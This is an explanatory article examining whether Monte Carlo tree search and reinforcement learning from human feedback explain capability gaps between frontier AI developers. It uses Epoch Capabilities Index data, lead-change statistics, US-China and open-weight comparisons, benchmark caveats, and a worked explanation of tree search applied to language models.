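# Do Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning from human feedback explain the capability gap between AI developers?

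## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A large language model is a program that produces answers, essays and computer code by predicting text piece by piece. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. The capability gap between two developers is the difference in capability between their best models at a given date. Analysts measure it in points on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or in the months the weaker developer needs to match a level the stronger one has already reached.

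When one AI developer pulls ahead, some observers credit techniques that researchers have known for years. They usually name Monte Carlo tree search, which comes from game-playing programs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots. On this view, rivals only have to apply the same techniques to catch up, so no lead will last long. Whether this is right matters to investors valuing the leading company, to governments hoping to hold a rival country back by restricting chip exports, and to anyone who must repair vulnerable software before a dangerous ability spreads.

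### Where search and feedback enter a model's training

Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, usually the largest stage, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and adjusts it after its errors. Post-training is all the training that follows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that from 2020 to 2023 companies mainly scaled up pretraining, with a tiny amount of other training on top. In 2024, he wrote, they started to scale up a further stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

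In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next step given the situation so far, and a reward is a number that scores the result. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model tries the same arithmetic problem ten times and gets it right three times. The developer gives those three attempts a reward of 1 and the other seven 0, then adjusts the model so that text like the correct attempts becomes more likely.

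Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that the developer has trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check instead, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or running a test that its code must pass.

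Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is an algorithm that explores a tree of possible next steps and spends more of its trials on branches that have done well or that it has hardly tried. A developer can run such a search while the model is answering, so that the program tries several continuations and returns the best one it found. This doesn't change the model, and the search has to be run again for every question. The developer can also run the search during training, keep the best solutions as examples, and train the model to produce them directly, so that the finished model needs no search to answer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the standard example of how much a network can learn from search. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had long found it mysterious that a ten-layer network could replace such a deep simulation of the game. Anyone who wants to know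 whether a language model's ability comes from search therefore has to ask about its training too, which outsiders see much less of.

### The claim in three steps

No single well-known text makes the whole argument. Its parts lie scattered over several years of commentary, and put together they come to this:

1. The leader's advantage comes from search and feedback training.
2. These are known techniques, not fundamental discoveries.
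3. So rivals will soon use them as well, and the lead will be short.

The part of the claim with the longest record is that the techniques are old. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters that it was "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*). According to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, LeCun named RLHF among the ingredients and credited it to DeepMind. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* added that OpenAI had itself used feedback training since before ChatGPT. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Carpenter found that AI researchers generally agreed with him on the substance. LeCun also expected OpenAI to face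 competition soon from companies with access to the same technology. But he denied that OpenAI was far ahead, and he did not say that RLHF had given it a lead.

Forecasts of a short lead often rest on grounds other than search or feedback. In July 2023, Patel and Wong called OpenAI's GPT-4 "replicable" and "not magic" in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match it "in the near term". Their reasons concerned the model's architecture and the cost of running it. They also thought OpenAI would keep an edge through its many users, its engineers and its ability to move ahead with future models. So rivals could match GPT-4 and still trail OpenAI's newer models.

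Frank went further in *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*. He saw no meaningful proprietary improvement in language models since ChatGPT, and concluded that building a capable model mostly requires the belief that it is possible, a simple design, computing power and data. The technology analyst Benedict Evans made the broadest version of the claim in February 2026, when he wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that no known mechanism lets one company build a lead that others could never match. This is a fairly weak claim, since a lead that rivals can eventually match may still last for years.

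Tree search came into the discussion in November 2023, after press reports of an OpenAI project called Q\*. The forum user Burny gathered the speculation in *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs* (2023). One guess was that OpenAI had applied AlphaGo-style tree search to the sequence of tokens a model writes, and another commentator remarked that academics had been exploring similar ideas for a while. One reader in the comments expected that "other players will catch up soon" if Q\* was a simple application of reinforcement learning to language models. This was a conditional guess about a project that nobody outside OpenAI had seen.

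Beren (2026) came closest to stating the claim in full, in the April post *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, but credited neither MCTS nor RLHF. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Beren suspected that this skill came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that Anthropic was probably the first developer to train a model seriously on breaking into and defending software. He thought the task ideal for RLVR because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one, and because Anthropic already had the sandboxes in which its models practised programming. He argued that other laboratories and the open-source community could rebuild the training and the sandboxes, and that open models would likely reach similar strength within a year. Beren called his post "highly speculative" and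 had no inside information. His view that other laboratories could catch up soon looked reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some people have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But GPT-5.5 comes from another leading laboratory, so it is no evidence about open models, and we can't tell from the scores how OpenAI achieved them.

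### Why would rivals not already use a known technique?

A technique that every developer knows and uses equally well cannot explain why one of them leads. If the technique is common knowledge and still explains the lead, rivals must either not use it or get less out of it. The sources give different reasons why that might happen, and how long the lead is likely to last depends on which reason applies.

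Beren attributed the gap to priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and OpenAI more on science and mathematics, so Anthropic had the practice environments for cyber training first. He thought the constraint was the work of building environments and collecting enough worked examples for the model to succeed occasionally at first, rather than computing power. A model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. In his view, a competitor that does the same work can catch up fairly quickly.

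A reply in the Q\* discussion objected that "simple" does not mean "easy to copy", because the details matter. People had been trying for years to apply reinforcement learning to language models, and published progress had been slow and laborious. Everyone already assumed that some kind of search or self-play had to work. The valuable knowledge was how to keep one particular version from breaking down or stalling. This is harder to learn with neural networks, because a badly flawed setup often works well enough to mislead its builders for a long time. The writer also distrusted the feeling that a technique had been obvious all along. After DeepMind's AlphaZero, people found a dozen earlier papers that supposedly contained the idea, but none of them had made it easy to invent. The writer expected that how soon others could follow OpenAI would depend on how much it published or leaked. This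 is a good objection to assuming that a lead will be short because the general technique is known, but it doesn't establish how long any particular set of details stays secret.

Amodei emphasised money and chips. Writing just after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1, he agreed that several companies could now build such models if they started from a strong pretrained one, but he thought this would hold only "temporarily". Spending on the new reinforcement learning stage was still so small that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and almost any serious developer could afford that. Once companies spent hundreds of millions or billions on the stage, he expected the number of competitors to shrink again. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he runs one of the companies that would benefit and was arguing for export controls on chips.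 Still, he identifies a possibility that the three-step claim leaves out, which is that a public technique can be cheap to copy at first and later favour whoever can pay to run it at scale.

### A test for whether a technique explains a gap

A technique explains a capability gap between two developers only if all of the following hold:

- **The leader uses it.** Speculation about a secret project does not establish this. A paper, a statement by the developer or some other direct evidence might.
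- **It adds enough capability.** The gain has to be comparable in size with the gap, on the same kind of task. A method that makes answers more pleasant to read will not account for a lead in mathematics.
- **Rivals lack it, or use it less well.** Otherwise it raises both sides and leaves the distance between them as it was.

Evidence about the leader alone cannot settle the last condition, which makes it the easiest to forget. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the AI research institute Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. It relied on the same principle, that a technique narrows the gap only if it gives a larger boost to the company with less compute. If both gain equally, the ten-fold difference in compute remains.

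Passing the test would not prove that the lead will be short, because that also depends on how fast rivals can acquire what they lack.

### Progress over time and the gap at one date

A technique can improve models without explaining the gap between their developers. Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have models that score 50 and 40 on a benchmark, and Alder is ahead because it has ten times as much computing power. Both then adopt tree search, Alder in April and Birch in October, and it adds 20 points to each model's score while everything else stays the same.

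| Month | Alder | Birch | Gap | Part of the gap due to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| April | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| October | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Both models gained 20 points between January and October, all from search. Search doesn't explain why Alder is ahead in October, because both companies have it. Alder's 10-point lead is the same lead that its computing power gave it in January. Somebody who looked only at Alder would see the best model and a large gain from a famous technique, and could easily conclude that the technique had put Alder in front.

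The claim is closer to true in April, when search explains 20 of the 30 points. A forecaster would be right to expect that part of the lead to vanish within the year, but wrong to expect Birch to catch up completely.

Statistical work on real models makes the same separation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of this form to the benchmark scores of hundreds of models:

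$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the score of model $i$, converted to log-odds, and $c_i$ is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The term $\delta_t$ stands for the efficiency that all developers share in period $t$, $\nu_j$ for the lasting efficiency advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ for whatever is peculiar to the single model. Now take two models, A and B, from different developers in the same period, and subtract one equation from the other:

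$$Y_A - Y_B = \beta_c \log\frac{c_A}{c_B} + (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

The shared term $\delta_t$ cancels. A technique that every developer uses equally well is part of that term, so it can produce years of progress without contributing to the difference between A and B. If we instead compare two models from one developer at different dates, $\nu_j$ cancels and $\delta_t$ remains.

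The equation is less helpful for a short-lived technical lead like Alder's in April, which is the kind the claim describes. Because $\nu_j$ is constant over the whole period, it captures only lasting advantages. Mertens and colleagues note that a company's temporary innovations may end up in $\varepsilon_i$, together with fine-tuning choices and the accidents of a particular training run. Short-lived leads are therefore the hardest to isolate with this method. A large $\nu_j$ also doesn't identify any one technique, because it includes the effects of better data and engineering.

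Real techniques also do not always help every developer equally. Epoch AI observes that some innovations save proportionally more compute the more of it a developer has, and gives as an example the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Suppose that search adds 20 points for Alder but only 12 for Birch, which has too few chips to run as much of it. The gap in October is then 18 points instead of 10. Search meets all the conditions of the test, because Birch uses it less well, but the reason is that Birch lacks computing power. Even if Birch's engineers knew everything about tree search that Alder's engineers know, the gap would remain 18 points until Birch had more chips.

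## How far apart are the leading developers?

We need to know how large the gap is before we can judge whether a technique adds enough to explain it. A single benchmark is a poor guide because the best models usually score close to the maximum within one to three years. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model.

### From many benchmarks to one score

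The ECI rests on a statistical model with one number for each AI model and two for each benchmark:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b])$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results it has collected, rather than setting the difficulties by hand.

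On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and a model at 155 should score 73%. A model at 170 should score 98%, and one at 175 about 99%. The same five-point difference in capability is easy to see in the middle of the benchmark's range but hard to see near the top, which is what people mean when they call a benchmark saturated.

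The scale relies on models that have taken several tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 1% on a much harder mock competition exam. The small model Mistral 7B scored 54% on GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored about 90% on the competition exam. Because GPT-4 took both tests, Mistral 7B and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch owns the index, but Google DeepMind, one of the developers on the scale, funded the paper behind the method.

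Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the evaluation organisation METR. At that rate, a model with a 2-point lead would complete tasks about a third longer.

### From points to months

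Dividing a gap in points by the rate at which the best score is rising gives the gap in time. Epoch AI put that rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. In September 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. That two-point gap is roughly seven weeks at 15 points a year and would have been about three months at 8.

OpenAI was first in September but third at best by November. The blogger thezvi reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 169.8. That puts Anthropic ahead by 3.6 points, or about three months.

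Another way to measure lag, which needs no assumption about the rate of progress, is to look up when the leaders first reached the follower's score. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Kimi K3 was also 5.2 points below the leader at the time, and on Epoch's latest estimate the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by that rate gives nearly the same lag.

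Both methods are less exact than they look. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, so its lag could be anywhere from about two and a half to six and a half months, even if we treat the leader's score as certain. Among the top American developers, the uncertainty is larger than the gap. Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro in June with a score of 162.5 against 161.7, but each score has an interval about six points wide.

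### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) published the finding in early July, so the count predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

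The seven-week figure is weaker evidence of short leads than it seems, because it counts changes of model, and a developer often overtakes itself. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models also shows 17 changes, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. Only nine moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 to June 2026 with another four. Some of the margins were also tiny, with GPT-5 Pro beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

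The company that built the best model can stay ahead for half a year or more, even though the model itself is soon out of date. The company's lead matters more for the claim about techniques, because a developer keeps what it knows when it replaces a model.

### Three gaps that get mixed up

"The gap" in AI may mean the difference in capability between the top American developers, between closed and open-weight models, or between American and Chinese developers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

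The table lists the best model from each of eight developers in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, before it included GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The last column converts each model's shortfall from Claude Fable 5 into years, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | none |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3 weeks |
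| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 months |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 months |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 months |

Among the top American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI were weeks apart, while Google, xAI and Meta trailed them by about as much as the Chinese companies did. Google had risen to second place by November. The order also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark (69.9% to 61.2%) but behind it on a business workflow benchmark (51.4% to 53.9%).

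**Between closed and open-weight models.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that on cyber tasks the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The study covers only cyber tasks, although NDTV presented it in July 2026 as a finding about AI in general. The same two models look further behind on the ECI, where the frontier passed GLM-5.2's score about seven months before that model's release and DeepSeek V4-Pro's about eight and a half months before its release. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

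The strongest open-weight models are too large to run at home. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier.

**Between American and Chinese developers.** The newsletter ChinaTalk cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average over several years. The table's 4.4 months for Kimi K3 is compatible with that average, because a follower's lag drops on the day it releases a model and then grows again. On 15 July, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, nearly eight months behind by the same calculation. Kimi K3's release the next day cut the lag almost in half.

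The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are different, though analysts often use them interchangeably because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba keeps the larger version of its Qwen 4 closed, and the American company Thinking Machines publishes open weights. If a Chinese company closed its best model, the open-weight gap could widen even if Chinese capability had not changed.

Some rankings show hardly any Chinese lag. NDTV reported that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard, where users vote between the outputs of competing models, within hours of its launch. Epoch AI leaves such rankings out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1. The leaderboard is also narrower than the ECI, and a model can win users' votes on coding while falling well short of the frontier in other fields.

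### Is the Chinese lag growing?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones could grow to as much as nine months. The article cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and new defences against training on American models' outputs. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips.

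Some of the growth in that forecast comes from its starting point. Tom's Hardware described a rise from "three to six months" to nine, but the lower figure is Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models. Starting from Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models, the rise would be two months. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is no larger than that average. Its author thought the gap had probably widened since then because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. That is plausible, but by the same logic the next strong Chinese model will narrow it.

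The most striking figure in the article is an 18-point gap on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from its own set of tests. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the Chinese developers, whereas Google and Meta had not been ahead on the ECI in August. The gap is large, but there is no standard way to convert it into months. Artificial Analysis had also recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, such as a test of how often a model makes things up, so an unknown part of the widening comes from the change in the index. The evidence for a growing lag is therefore thin so far, and the shortage of chips is a better reason to expect one.

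### Why the same model gets different scores

Changes to an index can mislead anyone who compares scores from different months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported 64.9 points for Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. These scores come from different versions of the index, so their similarity doesn't show that Anthropic made no progress in those five months. A change can also reorder the models within days. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* carried an early assessment in which Astra performed about as well as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, after a revision of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1 at the top.

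ECI scores also change, because Epoch re-estimates all of them when it adds models and benchmarks. In the September data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. Epoch AI's later page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists them at 152 and 153. The gap between them shrank from about eleven weeks to less than four, although neither model had changed. Revisions of this size match OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September, and they are also a reason not to subtract Astra's 167 from Fable 5.2's 173.4.

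Which company leads on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's memory. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with one adapted to its developer's own tools. thezvi noted that the first score was a record, while the second fell short of Astra's 98.6%.

Safeguards can lower a score too. Claude Fable 5 refused some questions that its filters flagged as dangerous, and testers could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that Artificial Analysis passed roughly 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8 when it tested Fable 5, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's answers.

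Developers can make their models look better than they are by training towards well-known benchmarks or publishing only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It still sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. An average over many fields can also hide a large lead in one of them, such as Claude Mythos's lead in cyberattack skills.

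### Release dates and internal dates

All the estimates in months above start from the day a model became public. Developers finish models earlier than that, and some wait much longer than others. If $R$ is the lag between two comparable releases, and the leader and the follower hold their models back for $h_L$ and $h_F$ months, then the lag between the dates on which they had the models is

$$R + h_L - h_F$$

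Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The public sees a lag of three months, although the rival was seven months behind.

The correction cancels when both companies wait equally long before releasing a model, so it matters less between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both often keep their strongest models internal for months. Chinese developers tend to release quickly, so the ChinaTalk analysis adds two months to Epoch's seven, for a true American lead of about nine months. Tom's Hardware also gave nine months in November, but as a forecast of how far the public gap might grow, whereas ChinaTalk's figure describes a lead that already exists inside the companies. The two extra months are a personal estimate that outsiders can't check closely, because developers seldom publish when they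 finished a model. Outsiders may have even less to go on with a model like Claude Mythos 5, which independent testers could not score at all because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

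## How does Monte Carlo tree search work, and does it work on language?

The leading American developers are often only weeks or a few months apart. Monte Carlo tree search could explain even a gap that small only if it improved language models more than using the same computing power without it. It helped programs beat the best human players at board games. Researchers have tried for several years to repeat this with language, and most of the gains they report in fair comparisons are small.

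### What happens in one trial

The tree begins with the current situation, such as a Go board or the first lines of a solution to a mathematics problem. Each branch is a possible next step and leads to a new situation with its own branches. The tree for Go is too large to search in full. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026 that a player has up to 361 moves to choose from and that a game can last 300 moves. That makes roughly $361^{300}$ possible games.

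MCTS builds only a small part of the tree, one trial at a time. Each trial has four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the current situation, the program chooses one branch after another until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. Expansion: it adds one or more possible next steps at that edge.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how likely the new situation is to end in success.
4. Backup: it passes this estimate back along the path, and updates the average result and the number of trials for every branch on the way.

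The evaluation stage has changed most. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical programs played the game out several times from the new position and averaged the results. Since AlphaGo, most programs have instead used a value network, which predicts the outcome from the position, so they don't have to search to the end of the game. When a program has used up its trials, it usually plays the move it tried most often.

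### The selection rule

AlphaGo and its successors select branches with a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees". At each situation the program takes the step $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

- $Q(a)$ is the average result of the trials that have gone through step $a$, here between 0 for failure and 1 for success.
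- $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave to step $a$ before any search. In a language model it is the probability that the model would write that step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).
- $n(a)$ is the number of trials that have gone through step $a$.
- $N$ is the number of trials through all the steps available at this point, so it is the sum of the $n(a)$.
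- $c$ is a constant that the programmer sets. A higher value makes the program explore more.

The part after the plus sign is a bonus for steps that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the program tries the step and grows slowly while it tries others.

Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem and could continue by substituting a variable, factorising or guessing an answer. The program has run ten trials and $c$ is 1.

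| Next step | Prior $P$ | Trials $n$ | Average $Q$ | Score now | Score after one failed trial of factorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 0.6 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Factorise | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Guess | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Factorising scores $0.6 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{10}/4 = 0.84$, so the program tries it next, although the network gave substitution twice the probability. If this trial fails, the average for factorising falls from 0.6 to $(3 \times 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.45$, and its bonus shrinks because it now has four trials. Its new score is $0.45 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{11}/5 = 0.65$. Substitution's score rises slightly to 0.68 because $N$ is now 11, so the program tries substitution next. If the trial succeeds instead, factorising scores 0.90 and the program tries it again.

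### Why AlphaZero learned so much from search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It used search both to choose moves and to train its network. The network's prior is a quick guess at good moves, based on the position alone. The distribution of trials across moves after a search is usually a better guide, because it reflects what the program found further down the tree.

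In the example, suppose that the three averages had stayed at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 however many trials the program ran. After 100 trials, the rule would have sent about 24 through substitution, 74 through factorising and 2 through guessing. Dividing by 100 gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi = (0.24, 0.74, 0.02)$, where the network had proposed $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

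$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log P_\theta(a)$$

which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The network learns to favour factorising in similar situations without having to search. The next search then starts from a better prior, wastes fewer trials on substitution and can look further along the good lines, which gives the network something better still to imitate.

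Researchers call this policy improvement. Jang pointed out that it is very different from learning only from who won. The result of a game doesn't show which moves helped, and a player can win despite several bad ones. Search suggests a better choice for every move, including those in games the program lost.

Oren and colleagues note that search is guaranteed to improve the policy when the value estimates are exact. If the estimates are only approximate, the search can choose a step that looks better but is actually worse. Go programs can keep this problem small because the rules determine who won each finished game and the program can play as many games as needed.

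### What is a move in a piece of text?

The rules of Go define the possible moves, but anyone who wants to search over text must first decide what counts as a move. If each token is a move, a 500-token solution makes a tree 500 levels deep. If each line is a move, the tree for the same solution may have only 20 or 30 levels, but there are vastly more options at each level. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token lines. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

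Researchers define a step in the tree in very different ways. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in their August survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. In ReST-MCTS\*, each point in the tree is all the reasoning so far. In LLaMA-Berry, each point is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, so the search looks for a better draft rather than a better next line. Smaller steps allow the search to guide the model more closely, but they make the tree larger, so searching it takes more computation.

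To keep the number of options manageable, programs usually consider only a few candidate steps written by the model. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) treated each line as a step, sampled a fixed number of candidates and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The step the model needs may not be among the candidates. If the model would write it with probability $p$, then $w$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^w$. For a step with a probability of 2%, 24 samples miss it about 62% of the time. Go programs don't have this problem because they list every legal move as a candidate.

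### Judging half-finished reasoning

The search also requires an estimate of whether an unfinished solution is likely to lead to a correct answer, which is much harder to judge than who is ahead in Go. A page of algebra can look tidy despite a wrong sign in its second line, and an awkward detour may be the only way to the answer.

Ugadiarov and colleagues dealt with this by training a value network on finished solutions. They had versions of Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, write many solutions to each training problem and kept 51 different ones. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The value network learned to predict this reward at each line of a solution, using only the text up to that point. This needs no human marking, but the labels are rough because a model sometimes recovers from a bad step or reaches the right answer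 by luck, and the bad step then counts as a good one.

People can instead mark each step as right or wrong, and a developer can train a reward model on these marks. Wei and colleagues report that this is expensive and that automatic substitutes still work only in narrow fields such as mathematics. They also report that a poor reward model can make search harmful. The search finds text that the reward model scores too highly, and finds more of it the longer it runs, so accuracy can fall as the number of trials rises.

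Outside mathematics and programming, there may be no reliable result to learn from. In *MCTS and LLMs*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for help planning a career. The program can't list the possible consequences of its advice or follow one of them to see whether the advice worked. Goedecke expected search to help in mathematics and perhaps with code, but he saw no way for it to produce a superhuman general planner. Research has mostly stayed in those areas. AlphaProof, one of the best-known systems to combine MCTS with a language model, works on mathematical proofs.

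### Jang's objection to counting visits

Jang argued against MCTS for language models because language is so open-ended that a model will most likely never sample the same next step twice. If every candidate is new, every visit count $n(a)$ is 0 and no candidate has an average result, so the PUCT rule ranks the candidates by their priors. The search then follows the steps to which the model already gave the highest probability. Jang suspected that this search might be too greedy and produce obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. In Go, by contrast, the list of moves is short enough for a program to return to the same one many times, and a dependable value estimate lets it stop looking ahead long before the end of the game.

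Jang thought "the jury is still out" on search over language, which Google researchers had tried in 2023 or 2024 using tree structures for reasoning. He said that looking ahead along several lines of reasoning might come back in another form, and that it suits mathematics better than business negotiation. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that language models already learn to do something like MCTS in their chain of thought, trying an approach and backtracking when it fails. Jang agreed that they do something like human reasoning without an explicit tree. If so, a separate search program would add less.

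The objection is strongest against a search that samples new text on every visit. A program like that of Ugadiarov and colleagues samples its candidates once and then treats them as the legal moves. It can return to any of them repeatedly, so the visit counts are informative again. The drawback of a fixed list is that several candidates may be the same idea in different words.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) gives examples of this problem. In one, the search had already explored a derivation by substitution eight times when it met two branches with one visit each. One branch used the same substitution in different words, while the other used a different method. The standard rule gave both the same exploration bonus, although only the different method was really unexplored. In a simplified setting with one best choice, Zhang and colleagues proved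 that if each inferior idea appears in $m$ equivalent versions, counting visits to each version separately eventually loses $m$ times as much reward as sharing one count among them.

To fix this, they estimate how familiar an idea is from the model's internal representation of the text. Each time the search reaches a representation, the program pairs it with a fresh list of random coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and trains a small add-on to predict them. Because the flips are random, the add-on's best prediction is the average of the flips it has seen for that representation. After one visit, that average is $+1$ or $-1$, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the expected square is $1/n$. A small output therefore means a familiar idea, and two wordings with similar representations share their count.

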